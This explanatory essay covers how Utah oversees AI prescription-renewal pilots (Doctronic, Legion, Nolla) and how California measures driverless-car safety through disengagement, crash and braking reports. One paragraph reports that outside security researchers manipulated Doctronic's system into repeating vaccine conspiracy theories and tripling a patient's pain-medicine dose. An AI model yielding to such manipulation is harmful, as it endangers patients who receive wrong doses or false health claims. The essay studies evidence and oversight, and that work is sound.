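Doctronic, which runs an AI health assistant, signed Utah's first agreement on prescription renewals in October 2025. The service went live in December (Deseret News, 2026), and the Utah Department of Commerce announced it in January 2026 in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. A renewal costs the patient $4.

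The contract is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which has signatures despite the word "draft" in its title. Its Schedule B, a plan that Doctronic wrote and the state adopted, describes each step of a renewal. The patient proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The software matches the name and checks a national prescription database for a more recent dose. The AI then asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent laboratory tests. If everything fits the clinical guidelines, it approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it sends the case to a physician. It may not start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

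Schedule B reduces physicians' supervision in three phases.

| Phase | Cases | What physicians review | What Doctronic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 patients | Every renewal decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy | How often the AI approves a request, how often physicians agree, and whether the prescription reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 patients | Every renewal decision, afterwards | The same, plus how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
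| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, with a separate quarterly analysis of escalated cases | The same, plus customer satisfaction and speed |

Schedule B states how many patients each phase covers and which rates Doctronic must measure, but it sets no rate that the AI must reach before the next phase. It also doesn't require the Office to approve each move to a new phase in writing. The Office can still end the agreement at any time for any reason, and its director can amend the plan in writing.

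In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Office and the Utah Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses the state's doctors, later described a stricter rule, under which Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" in Phase One before Phase Two begins. They gave no figure for "consistent safety" either.

Schedule B requires the reviewers to be licensed physicians but doesn't require them to be independent of the company. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the reviewers are Doctronic's own physicians and that the state has started an independent review. Until that review produces results, Doctronic performs, records and labels the work, and the state uses what Doctronic sends to decide whether to grant the AI more autonomy.

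### 250 patients, requests or decisions per drug class

Two published accounts describe the 250 differently from the signed agreement. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes it as the first 250 renewals in a given drug class, and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) as the first 250 requests in each group of medicines. Under the agreement, it is the first 250 patients across the whole service, and physicians review every decision about them. Schedule B contains no separate count for each class, though Doctronic may have described a more cautious plan, or the parties may have agreed on one later.

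If each of the 250 patients renews two medicines, physicians review 500 decisions before the phase ends. A count of 250 decisions per class would require at least 2,250 reviews, because the permitted medicines span at least nine classes, including cardiovascular, metabolic and mental health.

Counting each class of medicine separately would also protect patients who take less common medicines. The list includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots and can cause dangerous bleeding. Suppose 10 of the first 250 patients take one of them, and the AI handles all 10 correctly. Its true error rate for these medicines could still be as high as 26%, but with a single count for all medicines, it would move to Phase Two for them at the same time as for allergy tablets. In the Digital Apprentice, by contrast, an agent earns autonomy separately for each skill.

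Counting patients has one advantage over counting requests. Several decisions about one person draw on the same medical history, so they give the state less information than the same number of decisions about different people. This could matter for Doctronic, whose co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back almost immediately to renew a second or third medicine.

Schedule B counts patients "processed through the system" without defining the phrase, so "250 patients" can be read in more than one way. Data that Doctronic gave the state, which Nonalgorithmic cites from the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and the radio station KUER, show 2,317 requests from January to September 2026, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. If every request counts, more than 250 patients had almost certainly been processed by then, since otherwise they would have averaged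 over nine requests each. If only completed renewals count, the number of patients could still have been below 250, with an average of between two and three renewals each.

In August, about seven months after the announcement, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in Phase One. The agreement's first term ended in October but could be extended once, for up to a year. Nonalgorithmic described the service as still available in November.

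### What Doctronic reports to the state

Each month, Doctronic has to tell the Office how many renewal requests its AI accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed. It also has to pass on complaints, its physicians' observations, and excerpts from a random sample of successful and unsuccessful cases. The agreement gives the Office no role in drawing that sample. Doctronic must report any patient harm it "becomes aware" of, but Schedule B doesn't require it to contact patients afterwards to check for harm.

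About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published a status update in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. It had received two monthly reports, and neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. By agreement with the company, the Office was collecting safety data first and would add economic and public health outcomes later. It thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions about the AI's performance.

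The state published fuller results in May, covering the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% for reasons such as the patient needing new laboratory tests. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and 69% of the escalations. The table applies these percentages to 1,000 cases.

| The AI's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed | Total |
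|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| Escalate | 193 | 87 | 280 |
| Total | 848 | 152 | 1,000 |

Doctronic's public figure of 97% counts every recommended renewal that at least one of two physicians found appropriate. The second physician reviewed the renewals that the first didn't approve. Counting this way would move about 43 of the 65 disagreements in the table to the other column.

The pilot's agreement rate is 97%, 91% or 85%, depending on whether the calculation includes the second opinion and the escalations. The 97% includes the second opinion, which could only raise the rate because the second physician saw only cases in which the first had disagreed with the AI. If both physicians had reviewed every recommended renewal and both had to approve, the rate could not have been higher than 91%.

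If physicians would have renewed all the medicines in the cases they considered needlessly escalated, they would have renewed 742 of the 1,000. Software that approved every request would then have agreed with them 74% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, is about 0.61 for the table. The AI does much better than blanket approval, though a rate of 91% or 97% makes the difference look larger than it is.

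It is also unclear from the October figures what Doctronic counted. If the AI had recommended renewal for 72% of all 2,317 requests, that would be about 1,670 recommendations, yet it completed fewer than 600. The figures cover different periods, and "completed" may mean something narrower than "recommended". Some patients probably also gave up, failed the identity check or asked for a medicine that wasn't on the list. An agreement rate leaves out requests that never reached a decision, so the monthly report should include how many there were and why they ended.

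### Where the 99% came from

Before the pilot had produced any results, Utah's Department of Commerce described Doctronic's AI as matching human doctors' prescription recommendations in more than 99% of cases, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026).

The number comes from a study that Doctronic released in July 2025. The study impressed the department, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). Doctronic's two founders, Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz, co-wrote it. It compared the AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care video or phone visits. The AI and the clinicians made the same main diagnosis in 81% of visits, and their treatment plans aligned in 99.2%.

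None of this evidence covered prescription renewals. Urgent care deals with new complaints, whereas a renewal usually concerns a long-term condition and a medicine the patient already takes. The label was probably also lenient, because different diagnoses can lead to similar treatment, such as rest and a painkiller. That would explain why the plans aligned in nearly every visit even though the diagnoses differed in about one in five.

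When Doctronic's AI began handling renewals, physicians agreed with 91% of its recommendations on a first reading. The task and the label had both changed, so the drop from 99% doesn't mean that the AI got worse. But anyone who approved the pilot because of the 99% figure was relying on evidence about a different task.

### What a physician's agreement is worth

When a physician agrees with the AI, both may be right, both may be wrong, or the physician may have accepted the AI's answer without much thought. All three cases raise the agreement rate equally. The American College of Physicians (2026) argued in a letter to Utah's medical board that agreement rates alone can't establish that the AI is safe to use independently, and that the state should also find out whether the AI misses clinically important problems.

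The College also warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too much. In Phase One, a physician reviews the AI's decision, and so presumably knows it before forming an opinion. Doctronic could measure the effect by having physicians decide a random sample of cases before seeing the AI's answer. If agreement falls from 91% to 80% in that sample, some of the agreement in the other cases came from the AI's influence. Adding test cases with unsafe renewals would show whether reviewers notice them.

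The physician also depends on the AI for information. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the 91% refers to renewals that physicians considered appropriate given what the AI had gathered. Suppose a patient has started fainting when standing up, which can mean a blood pressure medicine is too strong, and the AI doesn't ask about it. The physician reads a reassuring summary and approves the renewal. The decision is logged as an agreement because the physician didn't see the AI's mistake in the interview.

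A patient's existing health record might reveal some of these omissions. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the state considered making access to that record a condition of the pilot, and weighed the advantages against how much information doctors elsewhere usually have when they renew a prescription. That comparison is fair for judging whether the AI meets the ordinary standard of care. It doesn't solve the labelling problem, because a reviewer needs information from outside the AI's summary to find what it left out.

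Doctronic employs or contracts the physicians who assign the labels, and it will need fewer of them once the AI works alone, so it has a reason to prefer that they agree with the AI. The physicians' own interests are less clear. They might want to please the company, but they also have medical licences to protect and would lose review work if the AI were given more autonomy. Their ties to Doctronic alone don't show that they were lenient. The state could check by having outside physicians review some of the same cases.

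Disagreement doesn't always mean the AI is wrong, either. Doctors differ about how recent a blood test must be, and Fierce Healthcare reports that when one physician asked for more information, the second usually disagreed with the request. The fairest benchmark would be how often two physicians agree when they review the same renewals independently. If they agree 91% of the time, an AI that agrees with them equally often may be about as consistent as a colleague. METR used the same idea when it adjusted its models' scores for how often maintainers accepted human code.

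Even perfect labels would leave the rate of rare, serious errors very uncertain. If physicians found none in 250 decisions, the true rate could still be about 1.2%, by the calculation used earlier for the Digital Apprentice. At that rate, an AI that renewed 100,000 prescriptions would make about 1,200 serious errors.

Phase Two would reduce this limit to about 0.3% if physicians reviewed 1,000 more decisions and again found no serious error. But Fierce Healthcare describes a different Phase Two, in which Doctronic checks only 10% of cases. For 1,000 decisions, that would be 100 reviews, and if none revealed a serious error, the limit from those reviews would be about 3%. The state should clarify whether it has changed the requirement in Schedule B, because the weaker version would provide less evidence than Phase One.

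The monthly samples in Phase Three are better for finding common mistakes than rare ones. Suppose the AI renews 10,000 prescriptions in a month, and 10 of the renewals are seriously wrong. With a 5% sample, each error has a 95% chance of being left out, so the chance that reviewers see none of them is 0.95^10, or about 60%. With a 10% sample, it is about 35%. Reviewing all renewals of the riskiest medicines and fewer of the others would probably make better use of the same physicians' time.

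### How Doctronic graded the disagreements

The state's status update also covers how serious the disagreements were. Doctronic classified each case in which its AI and a clinician had disagreed as "no risk", "minor risk" or "minor-to-moderate risk", using a published framework for rating medical risk that the update doesn't name. In their reply to the medical board, state officials similarly mentioned an "established academic scoring procedure".

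Some grading of this kind is necessary because an agreement rate counts every disagreement equally. Renewing an allergy tablet a week before a physician would have liked to see the patient counts the same as renewing a blood thinner for someone with signs of internal bleeding. A company that looked only at the rate could miss the blood thinner case, which ought to stop the pilot.

A published scale also makes it harder to invent convenient categories, but someone still has to choose among them. In Phase One, a physician stops the prescription before it can do any harm, so the grader has to imagine what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a patient takes a medicine that can affect the kidneys and last had a kidney test two years ago. Renewing the prescription carries little risk if the patient's kidneys are fine but could be dangerous if they have deteriorated, so the grade depends on which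 the grader assumes. Doctronic did the grading, and it benefits from the milder assumption.

The update doesn't give the number of cases in each category, so a reader can't tell whether "minor-to-moderate" describes one disagreement or most of them. It also covers only disagreements, so if the AI and the physician both overlooked a dangerous drug interaction, nobody graded the case. To check the grades, the state could mix the disagreements with some cases where the AI and the physician agreed, remove both answers, and ask outside physicians to rate the risk of renewing each prescription.

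Doctronic also had to decide what counted as a disagreement. In the state's data, physicians didn't approve 9% of recommended renewals because they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. As with interrupted coding agents, such a request is a correction only if the requirement already existed when the AI acted. Schedule B requires the AI to ask whether patients have had the appropriate laboratory tests. If the guideline for a medicine calls for a yearly blood test and the AI recommended renewal without one, it made an error. The AI did what it was supposed to do if the guideline doesn't call for a test and the physician was being especially careful. Counting a second physician's approval as agreement doesn't separate these cases, because that physician may also have overlooked the guideline.

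The labels also affect the AI's future behavior. Physicians called 31% of the escalations "overly cautious", and Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that Doctronic can "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response. A wrong "overly cautious" label could teach the AI to approve renewals it should escalate. The Office seems aware of this danger. TechTarget reports that the Office welcomed overcaution in a new system in its data sheet and said it was in no hurry to reduce it. Doctronic should start a new count after any such change.

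### The medical board's call for suspension

In April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on the regulation of doctors, signed a letter calling for the program's immediate suspension. They had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. They argued that a physician renewing a prescription has to reassess the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and check that the medicine still works, so renewals are not routine paperwork. Without this review, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

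The Office and the Division refused the next day. They pointed out that physicians were still reviewing every renewal, and that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and suggested many changes, some of which the state adopted. They also objected that the board should have acted in a public meeting.

The reply is a reasonable defence of Phase One. A physician who approves each prescription provides much of the protection the board wanted, at least if the physician reads the cases carefully. But a lack of harm in Phase One is weak evidence of the AI's safety, since the physicians may have prevented it. The AI's recommendations before anyone corrected them are better evidence for deciding whether to move to Phase Two. The board's objection also applies mainly to the later phases, when the prescription goes out first and a physician may never see it.

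State officials invited the board to review agreement and escalation rates as they became available. Those rates would be useful, but the board's doctors could contribute more by rereading individual cases, because the rates don't show which labels are wrong. The Office has since set up a joint working group with the board. In a June letter, the American College of Physicians urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence of their safety.

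About a month before the board's letter, outside security researchers showed they could manipulate the system behind the renewal service. Axios reported that they got it to repeat vaccine conspiracy theories and triple a patient's dose of a pain medicine, and that they said flaws remained after they warned Doctronic. The Office replied in its status update that the pilot's safeguards make harm to typical users much less likely, and that hard limits prevent the AI from dispensing controlled substances.

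Both may be right, because the researchers were trying to make the system fail and most patients aren't. But an agreement rate from ordinary patients is almost no evidence of how the AI responds to someone determined to mislead it. Some patients want a medicine they shouldn't have, and they can learn which answers lead to approval. A physician might notice this in Phase One, but in Phase Three the reviewers would see at most a tenth of these cases, and they would be reading a history the patient had made up.

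People also disagree about who is responsible if a renewal injures someone. The agreement leaves patients free to seek legal remedies, and it protects a provider from discipline by the Division if the provider's only role in a renewal was as its named prescriber. According to TechTarget's summary of her commentary, Michelle Mello of Stanford considers the agreement unclear about Doctronic's accountability. She also warns that once people have accepted an AI, its vendor may be able to change it substantially without facing the same scrutiny again.

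### Pass marks for Legion and outside auditors for Nolla

Utah's later agreements fill some of the gaps in the first one. Legion's AI renews psychiatric medicines such as common antidepressants, and the Utah Department of Commerce has published the agreement rates the AI must reach. Nolla Health's AI goes further than the other two because it issues new prescriptions for acne. Utah approved that pilot in October, and *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes its three stages of physician review.

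| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI may do | Renew about 190 common medicines | Renew psychiatric medicines, excluding controlled substances and antipsychotics | Prescribe from a short list of acne treatments for the skin |
| Physician approves before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Physician reviews afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to the 500th patient |
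| Later checks | 5–10% each month | Random sample each month | Sample each week |
| Highest error rate compatible with no errors in the first row of reviews, at one decision per patient | 1.2% | 1.2% | 3.0% |

To leave the first stage, Legion needs an agreement rate above 98% on its first 250 requests, which allows at most 4 disagreements. To leave the second, it needs a rate above 99% on the next 1,000, which allows at most 9. Neither of the rates Doctronic has published for its AI's recommended renewals would meet the first-stage threshold, since 91% means about 22 disagreements in 250 requests and 97% means about 7. The comparison is approximate because the two companies treat different conditions and may count disagreements differently.

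A pass mark makes the state's decision easier to predict and check. But an AI whose true agreement rate is 97% would have about a 13% chance of passing by luck on Legion's first 250 requests. And with 5 disagreements in those requests, relabelling one would be enough for Legion's AI to pass. The state should therefore decide what counts as a disagreement before the reviews begin and keep a record of the original label whenever someone changes it.

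Nolla's pilot has the fewest early reviews, although choosing a treatment for a new patient seems harder than continuing one a doctor has already chosen. Fewer reviews may be justified because the AI can prescribe only treatments applied to the skin, and mistakes with these usually do less damage than mistakes with heart medicines. If physicians found no errors through the 500th patient, the highest plausible error rate would fall to about 0.6%.

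Under Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the company may also share patient data with third-party auditors. The Office vets these auditors, who can use the data to validate Nolla's statistics. Doctronic's agreement has no such provision. Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that outside evaluators are part of the state's new set of health pilots.

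Nolla can't change its safety plan alone, because all parties must sign any amendment. This partly answers Mello's concern about later changes, at least when a change to the AI also changes the plan. The agreement also forbids Nolla from using its terms of service to exclude liability for harm the AI causes.

Nolla could judge its acne treatments by patients' results, which are a better measure than agreement with physicians. Patients can see after a few months whether their skin has improved, and they can report whether a cream caused burning or a rash. If Nolla asked every early patient, including those who stopped using the service, the auditors could compare the physicians' labels with these results and find any cases where a physician approved a treatment that didn't work or objected to one that did. For many of the medicines on Doctronic's list, the same comparison would need blood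 pressure readings, laboratory results or hospital records. These would take longer to collect but would show whether the renewals were good for the patients.

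## Driverless cars in California: disengagements and crashes

California began licensing self-driving cars in 2014, more than a decade before Utah let an AI renew prescriptions. As in Utah, a person supervises the system at first, and the company reports how often that person steps in. But once a test driver takes the wheel, nobody can observe what the car would have done, so someone has to judge whether it was about to make a mistake. For years the companies made that judgment themselves.

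### Permits earned by the mile

The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing cars with a trained driver in the driver's seat, testing them with nobody in that seat, and deploying them for public use. Robotaxi companies must also meet separate California Public Utilities Commission requirements, which the latest DMV rules leave unchanged, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

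Before April 2026, a company could move from one permit to the next without completing a set number of test miles. California DMV's *Order to Adopt Title 13, Division 1, Chapter 1, Article 3.7* now requires 50,000 miles with a test driver before a company can test an ordinary car without one. California DMV's *Order to Adopt Title 13, Division 1, Chapter 1, Article 3.8* requires another 50,000 driverless miles before deployment, and 25,000 test miles before a deployed car can use a new type of road. The company also submits a safety case, a structured argument that its cars are safe enough, and the DMV has to be satisfied that they pose no "unreasonable risk".

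This promotion rule, like Utah's agreement with Doctronic, sets no maximum error rate. The mileage alone is weak evidence of safety. If a car completes 50,000 miles without an injury crash, its true rate could be as high as one injury crash per 16,700 miles, by the calculation used earlier for the Digital Apprentice. Someone who drove 12,000 miles a year at that rate would have an injury crash about every 17 months. The DMV therefore needs to learn from events that happen more often than crashes, and for years it relied on disengagements.

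### When a takeover counted

The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode when a failure in the technology was detected or when safe operation required the test driver to take immediate manual control. For driverless cars, the definition covered deactivations required for the safety of the car, its occupants or the public. Each year, companies testing cars reported the location and cause of every disengagement, who or what had initiated it, and how many miles each car had driven.

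The word "requires" left companies a lot of discretion. Suppose a cyclist wobbles in front of a car and the test driver brakes. If the company decides that the car would have braked in time, it can treat the driver's braking as caution and not report it. The test for separating corrections from scope changes doesn't help here, because everyone wanted the car to avoid the cyclist from the start.

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, reported 124 disengagements in 635,868 miles (Waymo, 2016). It explained that its cars switched in and out of autonomous mode many times a day, so there were many thousands of disengagements a year, most of them routine. If the total was 5,000, for example, Waymo reported about one in forty.

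Waymo had good reasons to leave most takeovers out. It told its drivers to take over whenever they had any doubt, or when doing so would make the ride more comfortable. A rule that counted every takeover would make a company with cautious drivers look worse. The DMV had the same concern when it adopted the definition, and said it didn't want companies to report "each common or routine disengagement".

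Waymo's disengagement rate fell by 75% in a year, from 0.80 to 0.20 per 1,000 miles. Almost all of the drop was in disengagements for failures that the software detected, such as a broken wire or an odd sensor reading. These fell from 0.64 to 0.07, while takeovers that drivers made for safety fell only from 0.16 to 0.13. The 75% figure is therefore a misleading measure of how much better the cars drove. Waymo also chose how sensitive the failure detector was. It described its thresholds as conservative, but a company could lower its count by relaxing them.

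### Replaying the scene without the driver

Waymo judged whether a takeover had mattered for safety by replaying it in a simulator that its engineers had built. The simulator started from the recorded scene, left out the driver's intervention, and predicted what the car and nearby road users would have done. It could also create thousands of variations in which the car, cyclists or pedestrians moved at slightly different times, speeds and angles. Waymo used the results to identify the events that were significant for safety and needed prompt attention from its engineers.

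This is a sensible way to label an outcome that never happened. A driver who brakes early may have prevented a crash or nothing at all, and can't reliably tell which. The variations also help find near misses that ended well only because a pedestrian happened to walk slowly.

But the simulation's result depends on assumptions about how other people behave. If the simulated cyclist always swerves to safety, a takeover in a dangerous situation looks unnecessary. The company also has to choose what share of the simulated variations must end in a collision for a takeover to count as significant. Suppose drivers take over 400 times in 100,000 miles. In 60 of these cases, at least 1% of the variations end in a collision, and in 12 of them, more than half do. The company could defend either cutoff, but its rate of significant takeovers would be 0.6 per 1,000 miles with the first and 0.12 with the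 second.

Google's first report included 69 takeovers that drivers had made for safety, but according to Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, it singled out only 13 of them. Using this narrower label lowers the rate from one takeover per 6,150 miles to one per 32,600.

Waymo's 2016 report gives a short cause for each disengagement, such as "unwanted maneuver", but an outsider can't rerun the simulation to check the label. A regulator could test the simulator on real scenes in which nobody intervened, including some that ended in a collision, by hiding the endings and measuring how often the simulator predicted them correctly.

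### Counts that nobody could compare

Companies' first reports differed enormously. The table uses figures from ITS International's *Autonomous car data released*.

| Company | Miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes | 1,379 | 529 | 2.6 |
| Volkswagen | 14,945 | 260 | 57 |
| Google | 424,331 | 341 | 1,244 |

Tesla reported no disengagements. Judged by disengagements, Google's cars appear to have been almost 500 times as reliable as Mercedes' cars. They may well have been more reliable, but most of the Mercedes disengagements happened because the driver was uncomfortable with what the software was doing. The following year, Waymo treated many precautionary takeovers as routine and left them out of its report. The companies also tested on different roads, and a driver has fewer reasons to step in on an empty suburban street than in a busy city centre.

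People still looked to the annual figures as a measure of progress. For 2017, Waymo reported 63 disengagements, or one every 5,596 miles, according to Automotive Testing Technology International. Consumer Watchdog used that year's reports to argue that the technology wasn't ready to operate without a human driver. Only nine of the twenty companies that had to report gave specific data on why their technology had failed.

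Journalists criticised the reports too. *California dmv self driving car disengagement report 2018* warned that the vague definition let companies avoid reporting certain events, so the data could be misleading. Hawkins, in *Everyone hates California’s self-driving car reports*, saw the reports as a reminder of how few ways there were to measure success. A company could improve its figure by calling more takeovers routine, testing on easier roads, or encouraging its drivers to wait longer before taking over. Waiting longer would also make the testing more dangerous.

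### What companies have to report now

In April 2026 the California DMV abolished disengagement reports. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV agreed with the industry that other measures were more closely related to safety, and said the old rule had required companies to report any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. But the old rule's text was narrower, and the DMV had chosen that wording to exclude routine takeovers. If the reports still included too many routine takeovers, the main problem was probably that companies interpreted the rule differently.

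Companies now file several kinds of record.

| Record | What counts | Who starts the entry |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably | The company |
| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane, can't continue, and someone has to retrieve or drive it | The company |
| Hard braking | The car loses at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) while braking harder than 5 m/s² for half a second or more, where the speed limit is at least 35 mph | Software can apply the definition |
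| Crash | A crash that the federal reporting order covers | The company |
| Notice of noncompliance | A police officer sees an alleged traffic violation by a self-driving car | The officer |

According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), reports on crashes, immobilisations and mileage cover both test and deployed cars, while braking reports cover only test cars. Previously, companies didn't have to give the DMV crash or disengagement reports for deployed cars, although they did send in crash data. They were therefore required to report less just as their cars gained more autonomy. Waymo's cars drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and September 2025, more than half of them with passengers.

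Companies have to report every takeover in the new category of system failures "irrespective of the results of simulations", so they can't improve their record by leaving out the ones that ended safely in simulation. They file these reports monthly, with the time, location and cause of each failure.

But the company still decides whether the driver took over because of a malfunction. Suppose a car expects a pedestrian to wait, the pedestrian steps out, and the driver brakes. The sensors and software worked as designed, but the prediction was wrong. The company could call this a failure to drive reliably or an ordinary precaution by the driver. Waymo's 124 disengagements in 2016 included 30 for unwanted manoeuvres and 6 for wrong predictions about other road users. It isn't clear how many of these would count under the new definition. It could easily leave out the errors of judgment that matter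 most once the hardware works well.

The braking rule leaves much less room for interpretation because it relies on measurements. It also covers a likely cause of some crashes. The Assembly's briefing cites a study in which 58% of the self-driving car crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. A human driver who hits a self-driving car from behind may be legally at fault even if the self-driving car braked for no good reason.

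Immobilisations are also fairly easy to identify, and the DMV used to learn about them only from social media and the news. The report must state how long the car was stuck and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, but it has no field for the cause. In 2023, activists disabled cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods. In the report, such a stop would look much like one caused by a software error, so the company could get the blame for a failure it didn't cause. A car that blocks a lane for ten minutes and then drives on by itself doesn't count as an immobilisation.

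Since July 2026, a police officer who sees an alleged violation can issue a notice, which the company must pass to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The officer labels the violation and doesn't work for the company, so the company can't dismiss a run red light as unimportant. These notices will miss most violations, since officers see only a small part of the driving.

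### Crashes are harder to hide

A 2021 federal order requires companies to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The agency loosened the order in June 2025, giving companies five days instead of one to report serious crashes and exempting minor ones with no more than $1,000 in property damage. California now requires companies to send the DMV the same reports, and will keep the June 2025 requirements even if the federal government withdraws them.

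Companies reported 927 crashes nationwide in the 12 months before the Assembly's June 2026 briefing. Since 2021, they had reported 218 crashes with injuries and two deaths. Of the injury crashes, 183 caused minor injuries and seven caused serious ones.

A company can't easily leave a crash that injures someone out of the record, because the other driver, the police, a hospital or an insurer may have their own account of it. But if a car scrapes a pole at night, the company may be the only witness, and it also estimates whether the damage was over $1,000.

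Even when a crash is public, the company may control the most detailed evidence. In October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked them into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The car stopped, then drove on and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused its video before the dragging began. Companies must now store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before each collision for three years, and the DMV can ask for more. The required data wouldn't have settled the Cruise dispute, which was about what happened after the impact.

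### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles, according to the company's analysis of its driving through June 2026. This is much stronger evidence than a 50,000-mile test. Injury crashes are also a better outcome to measure than takeovers, since people care about injuries for their own sake.

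Waymo chose the comparison group, though, and the result depends on that choice. In its published studies, the company estimates the human crash rate from police reports and traffic data for the areas where its cars operate, because city driving differs from driving on quiet rural roads. It also adjusts for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Both choices are reasonable, but each involves an estimate, and too large an adjustment would overstate the human crash rate.

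Waymo had 18 injury crashes for every 100 expected from human drivers, or 82% fewer. If the benchmark were double the true human rate, the expected number would be 50, and Waymo would still have had 64% fewer. The advantage would disappear only if the benchmark were more than five times the true rate.

In these studies, Waymo counts any crash with a reported injury, whoever caused it. This avoids arguments about fault, which the company might otherwise settle in its own favour, but it counts minor and severe injuries equally. American drivers have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so they would be expected to have only about three in 270 million miles, which is too few to compare deaths reliably.

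Outsiders can check part of the work because the federal crash reports are public, but they depend on Waymo for the mileage. An earlier study used insurance claims, which people outside Waymo file, and also found large reductions. Waymo produced it with the reinsurer Swiss Re, so the study was only partly independent.

The 82% is also an average over everything the cars did, so, like a customer-service agent's overall resolution rate, it can hide poor results on one kind of task. A car that is very good on city streets may still be bad at recognising a closed freeway lane.

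### Barred from freeways without a crash

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In a separate incident on Highway 280, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and a driver's video of it spread on social media. The DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways six days after the Route 101 incident.

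Waymo emphasised that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and that its cars hit nothing (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The DMV, however, was concerned that the cars were still entering construction zones after Waymo had taken corrective action. Waymo then paused its freeway service nationwide, which had covered five areas, including Phoenix and Miami (full list in Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that this was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted Waymo's freeway rides in California.

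The Route 101 incident would not appear in a crash-based record, and it could easily be absent from the other new reports too. There was no test driver to take over, so it wasn't a reportable system failure. It would count as an immobilisation only if a car got stuck in a traffic lane and needed someone to move it. Deployed cars are exempt from the braking reports. There would be a police notice only if an officer saw the cars and chose to write one. However, the DMV can demand information after a credible report from another agency or the public, including one on a public platform. In practice, a bystander with a phone may label incidents like the one on Highway 280.

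The restriction also depended on judging something that hadn't happened. The state defines an "imminent hazard" as a substantial likelihood of severe injury if the cars keep operating while it investigates. The DMV therefore had to consider what would have happened if a worker had been standing where the cars drove, much as Waymo used its simulator to estimate what would have happened if the driver hadn't taken over. Here the regulator made the judgment, and it counted uncertainty against more autonomy. That seems right for a mistake that a whole fleet can repeat. When three cars with the same software enter the same closure, they have probably made a single mistake that the next car may also make, rather than three separate ones as human drivers would have.

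A company must now drive 25,000 miles before its deployed cars can use a new type of road, but those miles may not reveal such a mistake. If a car meets one construction closure every 1,000 miles, it will meet 25 in that distance. Even if it handles all 25 correctly, its true failure rate at closures could still be as high as 11%. Miles are a poor unit for rare situations, and the DMV would learn more from a count of closures.

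The DMV could at least make the demotion specific, because it can now restrict a company by road type, area or hours. Under the old rules it could only suspend or revoke a permit, so in August 2023 it had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in Cruise's fleet. Waymo kept its permits and could continue driving on city streets, where most of the evidence for its safety comes from.

To get the restriction lifted, Waymo has to submit data describing how it has fixed the problem and satisfy the DMV. Crash figures can't show that the problem is fixed, because the cars didn't crash in the closure in the first place. The DMV could ask how many closures the cars had encountered and how many they had entered. It could also set up closures on a test track, with layouts of cones and signs that Waymo's engineers hadn't seen, and record for itself whether the cars stayed out.

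## Anthropic's risk report and METR's review: a laboratory judging its own models

AI laboratories mostly decide for themselves how much freedom their models get, whereas California's DMV can order a company's cars off the freeway. Some laboratories now publish their reasoning in a risk report, a written argument about how likely their models are to contribute to a catastrophe. The report condenses a large number of tests, incidents and monitored sessions into a single label, such as "low", while an outcome log has a label for each piece of work.

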